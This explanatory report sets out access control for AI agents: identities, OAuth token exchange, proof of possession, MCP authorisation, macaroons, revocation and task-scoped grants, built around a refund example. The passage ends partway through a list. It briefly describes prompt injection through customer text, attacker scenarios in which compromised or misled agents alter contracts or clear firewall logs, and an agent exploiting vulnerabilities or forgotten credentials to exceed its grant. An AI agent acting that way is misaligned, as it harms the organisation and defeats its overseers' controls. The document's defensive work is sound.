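# Access control for AI agents: identity, scoped permissions, mediated tool calls and the evidence they produce

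## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as a privileged workload?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which data and systems. For most of its history it covered people and ordinary programs, but organisations now also apply it to AI agents, systems in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. An agent may read customer records, issue refunds or change server settings, so if it makes a mistake or someone manipulates it, the result can cost money or expose private data.

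One way to govern AI agents is to treat them as privileged workloads, which organisations already watch closely. To security teams, a workload is running software that needs access to other systems, and it is privileged if that access could do serious harm. Treating an agent this way means giving it its own identity, granting it only the permissions its task needs, and passing every action it attempts through a checkpoint it cannot alter or avoid.

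For example, Maya works in customer support at an online shop. She asks the company's refund agent to refund £40 for order 4417 to the card used to pay for it.

### The agent loop

An AI model on its own only produces text. It has no direct connection to the payment system, so the software around it, which developers often call the harness, makes the connection. When Maya sends her request, the harness passes her words to the model with a list of the available tools and their descriptions. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run an operation, here reading the record of order 4417. The harness runs the operation against the order database and adds the result (£40, paid by card) to the model's input. The model processes the whole input again and produces a second call, such as `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=40.00, to=original_card)`. The harness sends this call to the payment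 system and adds the confirmation to the model's input as text. The model then writes Maya a reply.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents in much the same way. An agent takes in instructions, gathers further context that depends on them, processes it, may act, and returns a response. The exchange between agent and model may repeat many times. The loop turned Maya's one request into two calls, neither of which she chose.

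Ordinary software always performs a step between the model proposing an action and that action being executed. Access control for agents depends on this step, because the software can block the action there.

### Principals, permissions and the guard at the door

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore also as the unit of accountability. Maya is a principal, and the refund agent can be one too. Authenticating a principal means verifying its identity, usually by checking a credential such as a password or a signed token. Authorising it means granting it access to something. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guard at the door. The guard has to know who may enter, and each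 visitor needs a reliable way to prove who they are.

A permission is one allowed form of access, so reading an order and changing it are separate permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, adds distinctions that agents make necessary. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, and its scope limits which operations the agent can perform, on which resources, with which values and for how long. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive operation or of a wider grant. Tool availability is separate from all of these. An agent with `issue_refund` in its list of tools can request a refund, but it might not have permission to issue one.

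Modern systems usually split the work of Saltzer and Schroeder's guard between two components. A policy decision point uses the rules to decide whether to allow a request, and an enforcement point in the request's path carries out the decision. When the agent attempts the refund, the enforcement point stops the call, sends the relevant facts to the decision point (which agent, acting for whom, which operation, what values) and acts on the answer. The company can then use one set of rules for many access paths, but those rules don't protect a path that has no enforcement point.

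### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that a program cannot get round is older than this vocabulary. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its defences kept outsiders away from the machine, which was no help against a malicious user who already had legitimate access. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the answer of an expert panel. Under a reference monitor, the system checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a matrix, with a row for each party that seeks access and a column for each thing it might reach. A matrix for Maya's company might look like this:

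| | Order records | Refunds up to £50 | Refunds above £50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | read | issue | none |
| Finance manager | read | issue | issue |
| Refund agent | read | issue | issue |

The agent's row grants access as broad as the finance manager's because the agent serves both of them. Each cell looks reasonable on its own, but the combination causes problems, described below.

Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that puts the idea into practice.

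The mechanism must always be invoked. Anderson argued that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Suppose a developer at Maya's company leaves the payment system's master key in the agent's configuration. The agent can now bypass the checkpoint and call the payment system directly. By Anderson's reasoning, the agent is now part of the security apparatus, so someone would have to verify a large language model completely, which nobody knows how to do.

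The access check must also be tamper-proof, because a program that can edit the check can bypass it. An agent must therefore have no write access to the policy, the enforcement software or the settings that turn either of them on.

Finally, it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Anderson had seen teams of hired attackers break into every system they tried. He concluded that an attack can reveal a flaw, but its failure doesn't show that a system is secure. Certification therefore requires a mechanism simple enough to examine in full.

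His example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check didn't solve the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had already defeated its attempts to protect itself.

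In a popular design, a second AI model reviews the first one's proposed actions. The size requirement rules out using this reviewer as the reference monitor, because nobody can test a language model exhaustively. It may still catch many problems as one layer among several. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, includes such a reviewer in a long list of recommended safeguards.

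Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes the system has already authenticated its users correctly, someone protects the machines physically, and the communications are secure. Even a perfect checkpoint in front of the payment system is of little use if it cannot distinguish the refund agent from an impostor with a stolen token.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this kind into eight design principles, two of which are now standard terms in access control. Least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. A less discussed benefit is that investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

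"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines complete mediation as the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The paper is also skeptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

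A hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows the risk of relying on stale authorisation decisions. An organisation deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. It adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier, grants the component broad access at start-up and never reviews its privileges. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can invoke account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

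Least privilege and complete mediation guard against different failures, and a system can satisfy one while violating the other. A checkpoint that inspects every call and approves them all provides complete mediation without least privilege. If a system grants narrow permissions but verifies them only once each morning, it follows least privilege but lacks complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, writing that a violation is a symptom of potential trouble that calls for careful review.

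### The confused deputy

A program can hold legitimate permissions, pass every check and still do something that nobody authorised. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and illustrated it with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, collected usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler write to the file because it had that permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

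Hardy blamed "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a particular file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file but, having none for the billing file, could not have asked the compiler to write there.

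Least privilege alone would not have been enough. If the engineers had limited the licence to the statistics file, the billing data would have survived, but a user could still have named the statistics file and wiped it. Hardy mentioned this in passing to warn readers who hoped to do without capabilities.

Maya's company has the same problem. Her row in the matrix caps refunds at £50, but the agent's row does not. If the enforcement point checks only the agent's row, anyone who can talk to the agent can obtain a £900 refund. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which a software-update agent has write access to the whole file system. An insider with no special rights asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. In another of the agencies' cases, an attacker uses a trusted procurement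 agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Every entry in the audit log looks legitimate because the trusted agent did perform each action, and the organisation is slow to notice.

### What carries over from privileged accounts

Organisations have long had to manage accounts with dangerous access. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), a draft NIST guide, described these accounts as rich targets for attackers. They include administrative accounts, emergency accounts and the service accounts that programs use to reach other systems. NIST had stopped work on the draft by July 2022, so it is not a current standard, but it recorded the familiar practice of putting a layer of security between users and powerful accounts, and monitoring and auditing what passes through.

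In practice, an administrator has a separate identity for administrative work and does not read email under it. The administrator requests dangerous rights only for a particular job, and the system withdraws them afterwards. A tool records the session so that a reviewer can check it later.

All of this applies fairly directly to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys, keep a registry of approved agents and deny access to any agent not on it. For high-impact actions, they recommend just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when needed. Logging applies too, but agents generate so much repetitive text that it is hard to extract anything useful.

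Many deployments skip the first habit. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes how people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents. If the refund agent logs in as Maya, the payment system records that Maya issued the refund, and nobody can later tell her actions from the agent's. Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, linked to the person or system operating them.

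### What does not carry over

An ordinary refund service also has a service account, but it differs from an agent in how its next action is determined. A developer writes the service's steps in advance: read the order, check the date, issue the refund, send an email. A reviewer can read that code and list the permissions it needs. If the service tries to read the payroll, it has a bug or an attacker has compromised it.

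The refund agent comes with no such list. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional systems fix the pattern of calls in code and keep control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent decides its sequence of calls as it runs, from natural-language text that mixes instructions with whatever it has observed. Maya's request, the company's policy and a customer's complaint all reach the model as text, so a sentence in the complaint can change what the agent does next. An attacker can write such a sentence on purpose, which is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, so its actions may vary even without an attacker.

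Hardy's compiler complicates this contrast, since it was conventional code and a user's input still misled it. But its engineers could inspect the program. Hardy thought fixing the problem would require examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, which is laborious but possible. An agent has no corresponding lines of code to examine.

As a result, least privilege and complete mediation both become harder to apply. Least privilege means granting only the permissions a job needs, but what an agent needs depends on the plan it picks. It could complete the refund by looking up order 4417 by number or by downloading the customer's entire purchase history and searching it, and the second plan needs far more access. Zhou and Zhang observe that permissions exactly matched to a needlessly intrusive plan still exceed what the task required. Complete mediation is harder because one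 call by the agent may set off effects in other tools, in other agents or at outside companies, which the organisation's own enforcement point cannot observe.

An agent can also act on a grant after circumstances have changed. For instance, it may repeat a refund request that timed out even though the first attempt succeeded. Conventional systems give each operation a fixed identifier so that the receiving service recognises a repeat. But an agent may respond to the timeout by splitting the refund in two or trying another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

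### What the official bodies advise

The six agencies behind the May 2026 guidance are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to secure agents within existing frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. They concede that governance designed for people does not always work well for agents. They say organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

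A £40 refund is hard to classify. The sum is small and can go only to the card used for the purchase, but the agent has to read customer records, which many companies would class as sensitive. The guidance opens with a recommendation that would exclude high-stakes actions, yet it also gives detailed advice on them, including joint sign-off by several agents and a person. The agencies probably expect organisations to use agents for riskier work than they recommend.

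The stated aim of NIST's work, by contrast, is to speed up adoption. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation controls both the agents and the systems they reach. The project would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper is largely a set of questions for public comment. One, which is central to the difficulty above, is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need.

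NIST's August post drew on the replies. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that most of the identity problems in current deployments are decades old and that existing standards already allow short-lived, tightly scoped credentials. They point to newer formats that can express narrow grants, but someone must still decide what each grant should contain, so the February question remains open. They also warn of a risk that goes beyond identity management: an agent under strict limits may still exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential, and so gain more access than anyone gave it.

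### Reach and use

A reader commenting on the NIST post argues that identity management cannot simply be extended to cover agents. Agents are probabilistic, the reader says, and permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

An agent can make mistakes without exceeding its permissions. If the refund agent can refund any order under £50, it can refund the wrong customer or pay a claim that the company should have rejected. The problem is worse when the permitted actions of several agents combine. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with authority to buy one item delegates to two others and allows each of them to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items.

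Yet the same is true of Maya, and of every employee with a company card. Employers still set card limits, and they add supervision and audit. A narrower grant can also prevent some misuse. If the grant covers only a single £40 refund for order 4417, to the original card, the enforcement point will refuse a refund to the wrong customer. Two kinds of misuse remain however narrow the grant. The agent can misjudge whether the customer was owed the money, which no permission can settle. It can also repeat a customer's address that it was allowed to read in a message to someone else, and a check on the original read comes too early to prevent that.

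## How does an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

An enforcement point can apply Maya's £50 limit only if it can identify which agent sent each call and which person that agent is working for. It has to get both from the credential that arrives with the call. Many of the credentials that companies give to agents identify neither the agent nor the person.

### Passwords and API keys

If the refund agent logs in with Maya's password, the payment system can't distinguish its actions from hers. The agent also gets all of Maya's access, including access that refunds don't require, and the company can't shut the agent out without changing Maya's password.

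An API key is a long random string that a service accepts from a program in place of a login. If a developer puts the payment system's key in the agent's settings, the payment system can tell which customer account the key belongs to, but not which program sent the request or that Maya asked for it. The refund agent, a nightly accounting job and a developer's laptop may all use the same key, and their requests look alike. NIST's August post adds that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that whoever finds one can use it.

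Some agents don't need a borrowed password because a user installs them on a laptop under the user's own account. The agent then runs with that person's permissions and access to their files, and other systems treat its actions as the person's. The post also counts this as impersonation.

It gives no figures for credential sharing and relies on public comments and conversations with people in the industry. These are good evidence that the practice worries identity specialists, but they provide little evidence of how many companies allow it.

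### Identity from the platform

If the company gave the refund agent its own password, it would have to store the password somewhere the agent could read it at startup, and it would then need another secret to protect that place. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, avoids this problem by relying on what the platform already records about a program. SPIRE, which is software that implements the standard, consists of a central server and a small program on each machine. The project calls this small program an agent, but this report calls it the helper because it has nothing to do with AI.

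SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which for the refund agent would go like this:

1. An administrator registers a name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent`, and lists the properties a program must have to receive it.
2. The helper proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued to that machine, and the server asks Amazon to confirm it.
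3. The server gives the helper a credential of its own, along with the registered names that programs on this machine may receive.
4. The refund agent's harness starts and asks the helper for a credential. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties, such as the user account it runs under.
5. If the properties match a registered entry, the helper hands over the credential for that name.

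The conditions can be specific. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives the example of a payments service that must run on a machine in a particular security group, in a particular section of the company's cluster, under a particular service account, and from a container image with a particular ID. A copy of the same program on a developer's laptop would not receive the service's identity.

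The credential is usually a certificate with a matching private key, and by default it lasts an hour. The helper automatically replaces both before they expire, and a stolen key is usable only until its certificate expires. SPIRE can also issue a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of fields that the receiver can verify. Vega recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it.

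This process is called attestation. It shows that a program with the registered properties is running on a recognised machine, but not what the model will do next. Even if the refund agent runs in the approved container with a valid credential, a sentence in a customer's complaint could lead the model to refund the wrong order. If an outside company hosts the model and the harness reaches it over the network, attestation covers only the harness. The company could replace the model without changing any property that SPIRE checks.

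Vega's checks cover where a program runs and how the company deployed it, which falls short of its stated goal of continuously verifying each workload's integrity. An attacker who takes over the program after it starts would inherit its identity.

Attestation is also only as reliable as the platform behind it. Someone who controls a machine's operating system can give false answers about which process is calling. This attacker can obtain only the names registered for the helper on that machine, but one who captured the central server's signing keys could create any identity in the company. For machines that no cloud provider can confirm, such as a server in an office, SPIRE can use a one-time code that an administrator enters when installing the helper.

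An agent's SPIFFE name stays the same whoever it is serving, so the refund agent has the same certificate whether Maya or the finance manager is using it. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. A task-specific identity could at least separate the two jobs, but SPIFFE deliberately leaves authorisation to other systems, so the user's name has to come from elsewhere.

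### Token exchange

OAuth is a family of standards for giving a program limited access to a service on someone's behalf. An authorisation server checks the request and issues an access token, which the program presents to the service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) extends OAuth so that a program can trade tokens it already holds for a new one.

An agent can act for a user through impersonation or delegation. If the refund agent impersonates Maya, it receives some or all of her rights, and the payment system can't tell them apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for Maya.

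For order 4417, the harness sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token represents the person the agent is working for, and the actor token represents the agent.

| Field | Subject token | Actor token |
|---|---|---|
| Who it describes (`sub`) | Maya | Refund agent |
| Intended recipient (`aud`) | Authorisation server | Authorisation server |
| Permissions (`scope`) | Read orders, issue refunds | none listed |
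| Who may act for her (`may_act`) | Refund agent | none listed |

The harness also states that it wants a token for issuing refunds at the payment system. The authorisation server verifies both tokens, confirms that Maya's token permits this agent to act for her, applies the company's policy and returns a new token:

```json
{
  "iss": "authorisation-server",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "exp": 1791381900,
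  "scope": "refunds:issue",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

Maya is the subject and the agent is the actor. The permission to read orders is gone because the payment system does not need it. The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970.

Adopting the standard doesn't guarantee delegation. If the harness sends only Maya's token, the result can only be impersonation. If it also sends the agent's token, the authorisation server's configuration determines whether the new token names both Maya and the agent. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. The agent can use its SPIFFE credential to authenticate to the server.

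Once the payment system has both names, it can apply both rows of the access matrix. Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration in which an agent acting for a user has only the permissions that both of them hold. One of its fictional users, Bob, has access to finance and administration, which lets him open three of five documents. When he works through an agent with access to finance and engineering, only finance remains, and he can open two. Under the same rule, a £900 request from Maya would fail because she has a £50 cap, even though the refund agent has no such cap of its own.

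Computing the intersection of the user's and the agent's permissions addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem, at least for requests above the user's own limits. The token only identifies the user and the agent, so a payment system that reads `act` and checks only the agent's unlimited refund rights is as exposed as before. Red Hat's policy also refuses any agent that isn't acting for a user, which is safe but rules out an agent that processes refunds overnight on its own behalf.

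Red Hat says it follows the pattern from Jones and colleagues, but its tokens put the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of the standard. A service that expected the standard order would treat the user as acting for the agent. McGuinness (2026) argues in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. Two companies could therefore exchange correctly signed tokens and still apply the wrong party's limits.

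### Making a stolen token less useful

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it. One defence is audience restriction, which uses the token's `aud` field to specify which service should accept it. An attacker who had taken over the order database could collect the tokens that the refund agent sends there, but the payment system would reject them because their `aud` field specifies the order database. The restriction doesn't help if the attacker steals a token meant for the payment system and uses it there.

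Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, report that many deployments have found audience restriction too cumbersome. Their alternative ties each token to a cryptographic key. The agent generates a key pair and signs its token request with the private key, and the authorisation server links the new token to the public key. On every later call, the agent signs a fresh proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The payment system checks the signature against the linked key. Someone who copied the token from a log could not produce that signature.

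A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which is where an instruction to pay £40 would normally go. If something changed the amount to £400 on the way, the proof would still be valid. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent such changes.

Signing requests with a private key is also weak against an attacker already inside the program. Fett and colleagues note that a browser can stop malicious code in a web application from copying the key, but the code can still have the browser sign requests with it. They see no feasible defence at this level other than keeping the code out. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, because a harness that signs every call the model proposes will sign the fraudulent ones too. Moving the key out of the agent's reach makes it harder to steal, but the component that signs on request still needs a way to decide which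 requests to refuse.

### What MCP requires

Many agents discover and call external tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification's July 2026 revision, makes authorisation optional. Servers that run over the network and support authorisation should follow the specification. Servers that run as a local process should instead take credentials from their environment, so their access control depends on how the machine's owner stores those credentials.

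When a network client calls a protected server without a token, the server refuses the request and tells the client where to find the authorisation server. The user approves the access in a browser, and the client receives a token that it sends with every request. Audience restriction is mandatory, so the client must name the intended MCP server when it requests the token, and that server must verify that the token was issued for it. The server must not accept or pass on any other token.

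If an MCP server sits between the agent and the payment system in Maya's refund, the ban on forwarding tokens means the server needs a new token to call the payment system. Token exchange fits this case well. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a front-end service trades the token it received for one that works only at the back-end service and lasts a minute.

The MCP specification's list of standards includes neither token exchange nor DPoP, so a company can meet every requirement on the list with plain bearer tokens that don't identify a separate actor. The authorisation server receives an ID for the client software, but this typically identifies an application, not the particular agent running in it.

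Permissions also tend to accumulate. If the refund agent holds a token for reading orders and then tries to issue a refund, the server should reply with the extra scope required. The client should then request a token covering that scope and every scope it had requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. After one refund, the agent can read orders and issue refunds for as long as the token lasts. The specification also tells clients to request only the scopes they need, which is hard to reconcile with requesting all the earlier ones again.

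### A second agent

Suppose the company splits the job. The refund agent now decides whether a customer is owed money, and a separate payments agent deals with the payment system. The payments agent receives a token from the refund agent and exchanges it for this one:

```json
{
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "refunds:issue",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
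  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent now making the call, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. An investigator could read the whole path from Maya to the payment system. But Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, not on earlier actors. If the refund agent may handle only orders from the past month, naming it in the inner `act` doesn't enforce that limit. Red Hat's demonstration departs from the standard by allowing only what everyone in the chain has permission to do.

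With nested names, the refund agent also cannot by itself limit what the payments agent may do. To pass on authority for order 4417 alone, it has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, which works only if the server is reachable and can express the limit. Macaroons, another token format, let the holder add the limit directly.

A macaroon uses a function called HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a short tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right tag for a message, and nobody can work backwards from a tag to the key. The payment system starts with a secret key K and computes a first signature:

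`sig(0) = HMAC(K, identifier)`

Each restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

`sig(i+1) = HMAC(sig(i), restriction)`

The payment system adds "at most £50" and computes `sig(1)` from `sig(0)`. It gives the refund agent the identifier, the restriction and `sig(1)`, but not `sig(0)`. The refund agent adds "order 4417 only", computes `sig(2)` from `sig(1)`, and passes the identifier, both restrictions and `sig(2)` to the payments agent.

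Suppose the payments agent wants to refund a different order. It would have to delete the second restriction and supply `sig(1)`, which it never received and can't recover from `sig(2)`. To delete the £50 limit, it would need `sig(0)`. It can add further restrictions, because that takes only `sig(2)`. When the macaroon arrives, the payment system recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the last signature with the one it received. Then it checks the request against each restriction.

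The guarantee covers only restrictions already in the macaroon when a holder received it. The refund agent still has its own broader version, and if it leaks `sig(1)`, the payments agent can drop the order restriction. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could use it within its limits. It doesn't show who added each restriction. Nested actor claims do list the parties, but not the limits each one set.

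Neither format tracks how much of a limit has been used. If the refund agent gives two payments agents a macaroon for the same £40 refund, both copies are valid. The same gap lets two agents each buy the one permitted item in Zhou and Zhang's example. Zhou and Zhang propose that, before each operation, the system check what is left of the shared limit and reserve part of it in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last of it. For refunds, the payment system or the enforcement point would have to keep that record, because checking a credential on its own can't reveal what another agent has already spent.

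### Standards and research on delegation chains

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several drafts on the problem. *Transaction Tokens* (Kasselman, 2026) describes tokens that carry the user's identity, the workload's identity and the authorisation context through a chain of services. For order 4417, each service could see that the work began with Maya's request. The design applies within one trusted domain, typically a single company's systems, so it would not by itself cover an agent that calls a supplier's agent. An April draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (IETF, 2026), argues that the format also carries too little context for services to apply fine-grained rules to agents.

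Another group of specialists, from companies including Amazon, Okta and OpenAI, wants to avoid new protocols where it can. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing workload-identity and OAuth standards to agents. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft as its own project. That is a sign of where the industry is heading, but the draft can still change a great deal.

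Researchers have gone further in tying authority to particular actions. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers several designs:

- Authenticated delegation, which South and colleagues proposed, uses identity protocols to link a user, an agent and the permissions that pass between them.
- SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. The payments agent could accept contact from the refund agent and still turn down a particular refund.
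- AIP uses signed credentials to bind authority to specific calls, so that a credential for refunding order 4417 would not cover another operation.
- CAPMAS combines macaroons with automatic selection of permissions, based on how closely their meaning matches the task.

By comparison, Zhou and Zhang consider the MCP specification's scopes coarse-grained. But finer credentials work only if the first grant is sensible and the services at the end of the chain interpret each restriction as its author intended. The cryptography in a system like CAPMAS prevents later agents from adding to the grant, but it can't correct a first grant that was too broad. In one of the survey's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, but the system issues a credential with the general permission "send mail". The mail service validates the credential correctly and will deliver to anyone.

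### Expiry and revocation

A signed token records a decision that the authorisation server made earlier, so Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on remembered authority checks applies to it. Token exchange can lengthen the time between that decision and its use.

Suppose the authorisation server issues one-hour tokens, and the refund agent gets one at 14:00. At 14:10 the company withdraws Maya's right to issue refunds. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event, and by default revoking the input token doesn't revoke the output token. The agent's token therefore works until 15:00. If the payments agent exchanges it at 14:55 for another one-hour token, the new token works until 15:55, an hour and three-quarters after Maya lost the right. The authorisation server can prevent this extension by checking Maya's current status at each exchange and refusing to extend the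 original expiry time, but the company has to configure it to do so.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the exposure but require more frequent requests to the authorisation server. The payment system could also check with that server that each token it receives is still valid. This comes closest to complete mediation, but refunds would stop whenever the authorisation server was down. A company might reasonably accept a five-minute delay in revocation for reading orders but require a live check before money moves.

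Delegation makes it harder to decide what to revoke. If the payments agent is working for both Maya and the finance manager, shutting it down because Maya lost her rights would interrupt the manager's legitimate work. VERA, another design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, represents delegations as a graph and revokes individual links, so the payments agent would stay available as long as one independent path of authority still led to it. MiniScope, also in the survey, cancels the session tokens that depend on a user's withdrawn authorisation.

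Cancelling every token still doesn't undo work in progress. If the payments agent hasn't yet sent the refund request, the payment system can refuse it when it arrives. Once the agent has sent it, only the payment system can cancel the refund. If the request timed out, nobody knows whether the customer received the £40. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and its authorisation, and treating the money as possibly spent until the payment system confirms what happened. Otherwise the company might release the £40 to another agent and pay twice.

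An agent's authority is easier to revoke than data it has already received. Once the refund agent has sent an email containing a customer's address, the recipient has the address even if the agent's token is revoked. A vendor commenting on the NIST post claims that its product can revoke access to data it has already delivered, which may be possible while the data stays inside software the vendor controls.

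## How is a task turned into narrow permissions?

Maya's request specifies an order, an amount and a card. The permission that lets the refund agent carry it out often specifies none of them. A typical OAuth scope for the job would be `refunds:write`, which covers every refund the payment system can make. Each limit that the company adds excludes some refunds Maya never asked for:

| The grant covers | A refund it still permits |
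|---|---|
| any refund | £900 on someone else's order |
| any refund on order 4417 | £400 on order 4417, to a stranger's card |
| £40 on order 4417 | £40 on order 4417, to a stranger's card |
| £40 on order 4417, to the original card | the same refund a second time |
| £40 on order 4417, to the original card, once | only the refund Maya requested |

Maya supplied every detail in the last row, so a person could write that grant in a minute. But agents handle too many different requests for people to write every grant, and many requests leave the details out.

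### Roles, attributes and detailed requests

A role is a bundle of permissions for a job. Support staff might have a role that lets them read orders and issue refunds, and the refund agent can have one too. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and a narrow role may read or change sensitive data that nobody intended it to reach. Roles suit jobs that stay the same, but the refund agent's job changes with every request, so a role narrow enough for Maya's refund would not work for the next one.

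Attribute-based rules compare facts about the request instead. For example, a rule could require that a refund be within the user's limit and that its order number match the one on the open support ticket. The same rule covers every ticket, so nobody has to write a new role for each one. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends combining such conditions with temporary credentials, and tightening the limits when an agent handles sensitive data. The facts must come from a source other than the agent, because an agent that supplies the ticket's order number itself can make it match any refund.

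Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, puts the details into the request for a token. For Maya's refund, the harness could send the authorisation server this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-4417",
  "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "40.00" },
  "destination": "original_card"
}]
```

The standard defines the container and a few common fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`. The company still has to define what a `refund` entry means, and the payment system has to enforce it. The standard also has no common field for the number of uses, so some part of the system must count them.

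Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue in *PAuth* that OAuth authorises a kind of operation, such as transfers, even when the user's task implies only one, such as sending $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same system, calls the mismatch structural because no scope, however refined, can express a value that depends on the task or comes from another server. Rich Authorization Requests partly address this criticism because they can carry values, but they don't help if the harness requests the token before it knows the amount, which only the order database can supply.

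A readable policy for the refund might look like this:

```
allow refund-agent, acting for maya, to issue_refund
  if order       = 4417
  and amount     = £40.00
  and destination = the card that paid for order 4417
use once, within 10 minutes
refuse everything else
```

The enforcement point has to look up the card itself, because the agent could supply the wrong one.

### The intersection rule

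Red Hat's demonstration allowed an agent only what both the agent and its user had permission to do. The same rule works with four layers. The resource owner, here the team that runs the payment system, sets rules for everyone. Maya has her own limits. The agent has a ceiling, which is the most the company ever lets it do for anyone. The task layer contains what this request needs. The agent may do only what all four layers allow:

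`effective authority = owner ∩ user ∩ agent ceiling ∩ task`

Suppose the agent could attempt six calls:

- a: read order 4417
- b: refund £40 on order 4417 to the original card
- c: refund £40 on order 4417 to a different card
- d: refund £900 on order 5120 to the original card
- e: refund £30 on order 4502 to the original card
- f: change a customer's address

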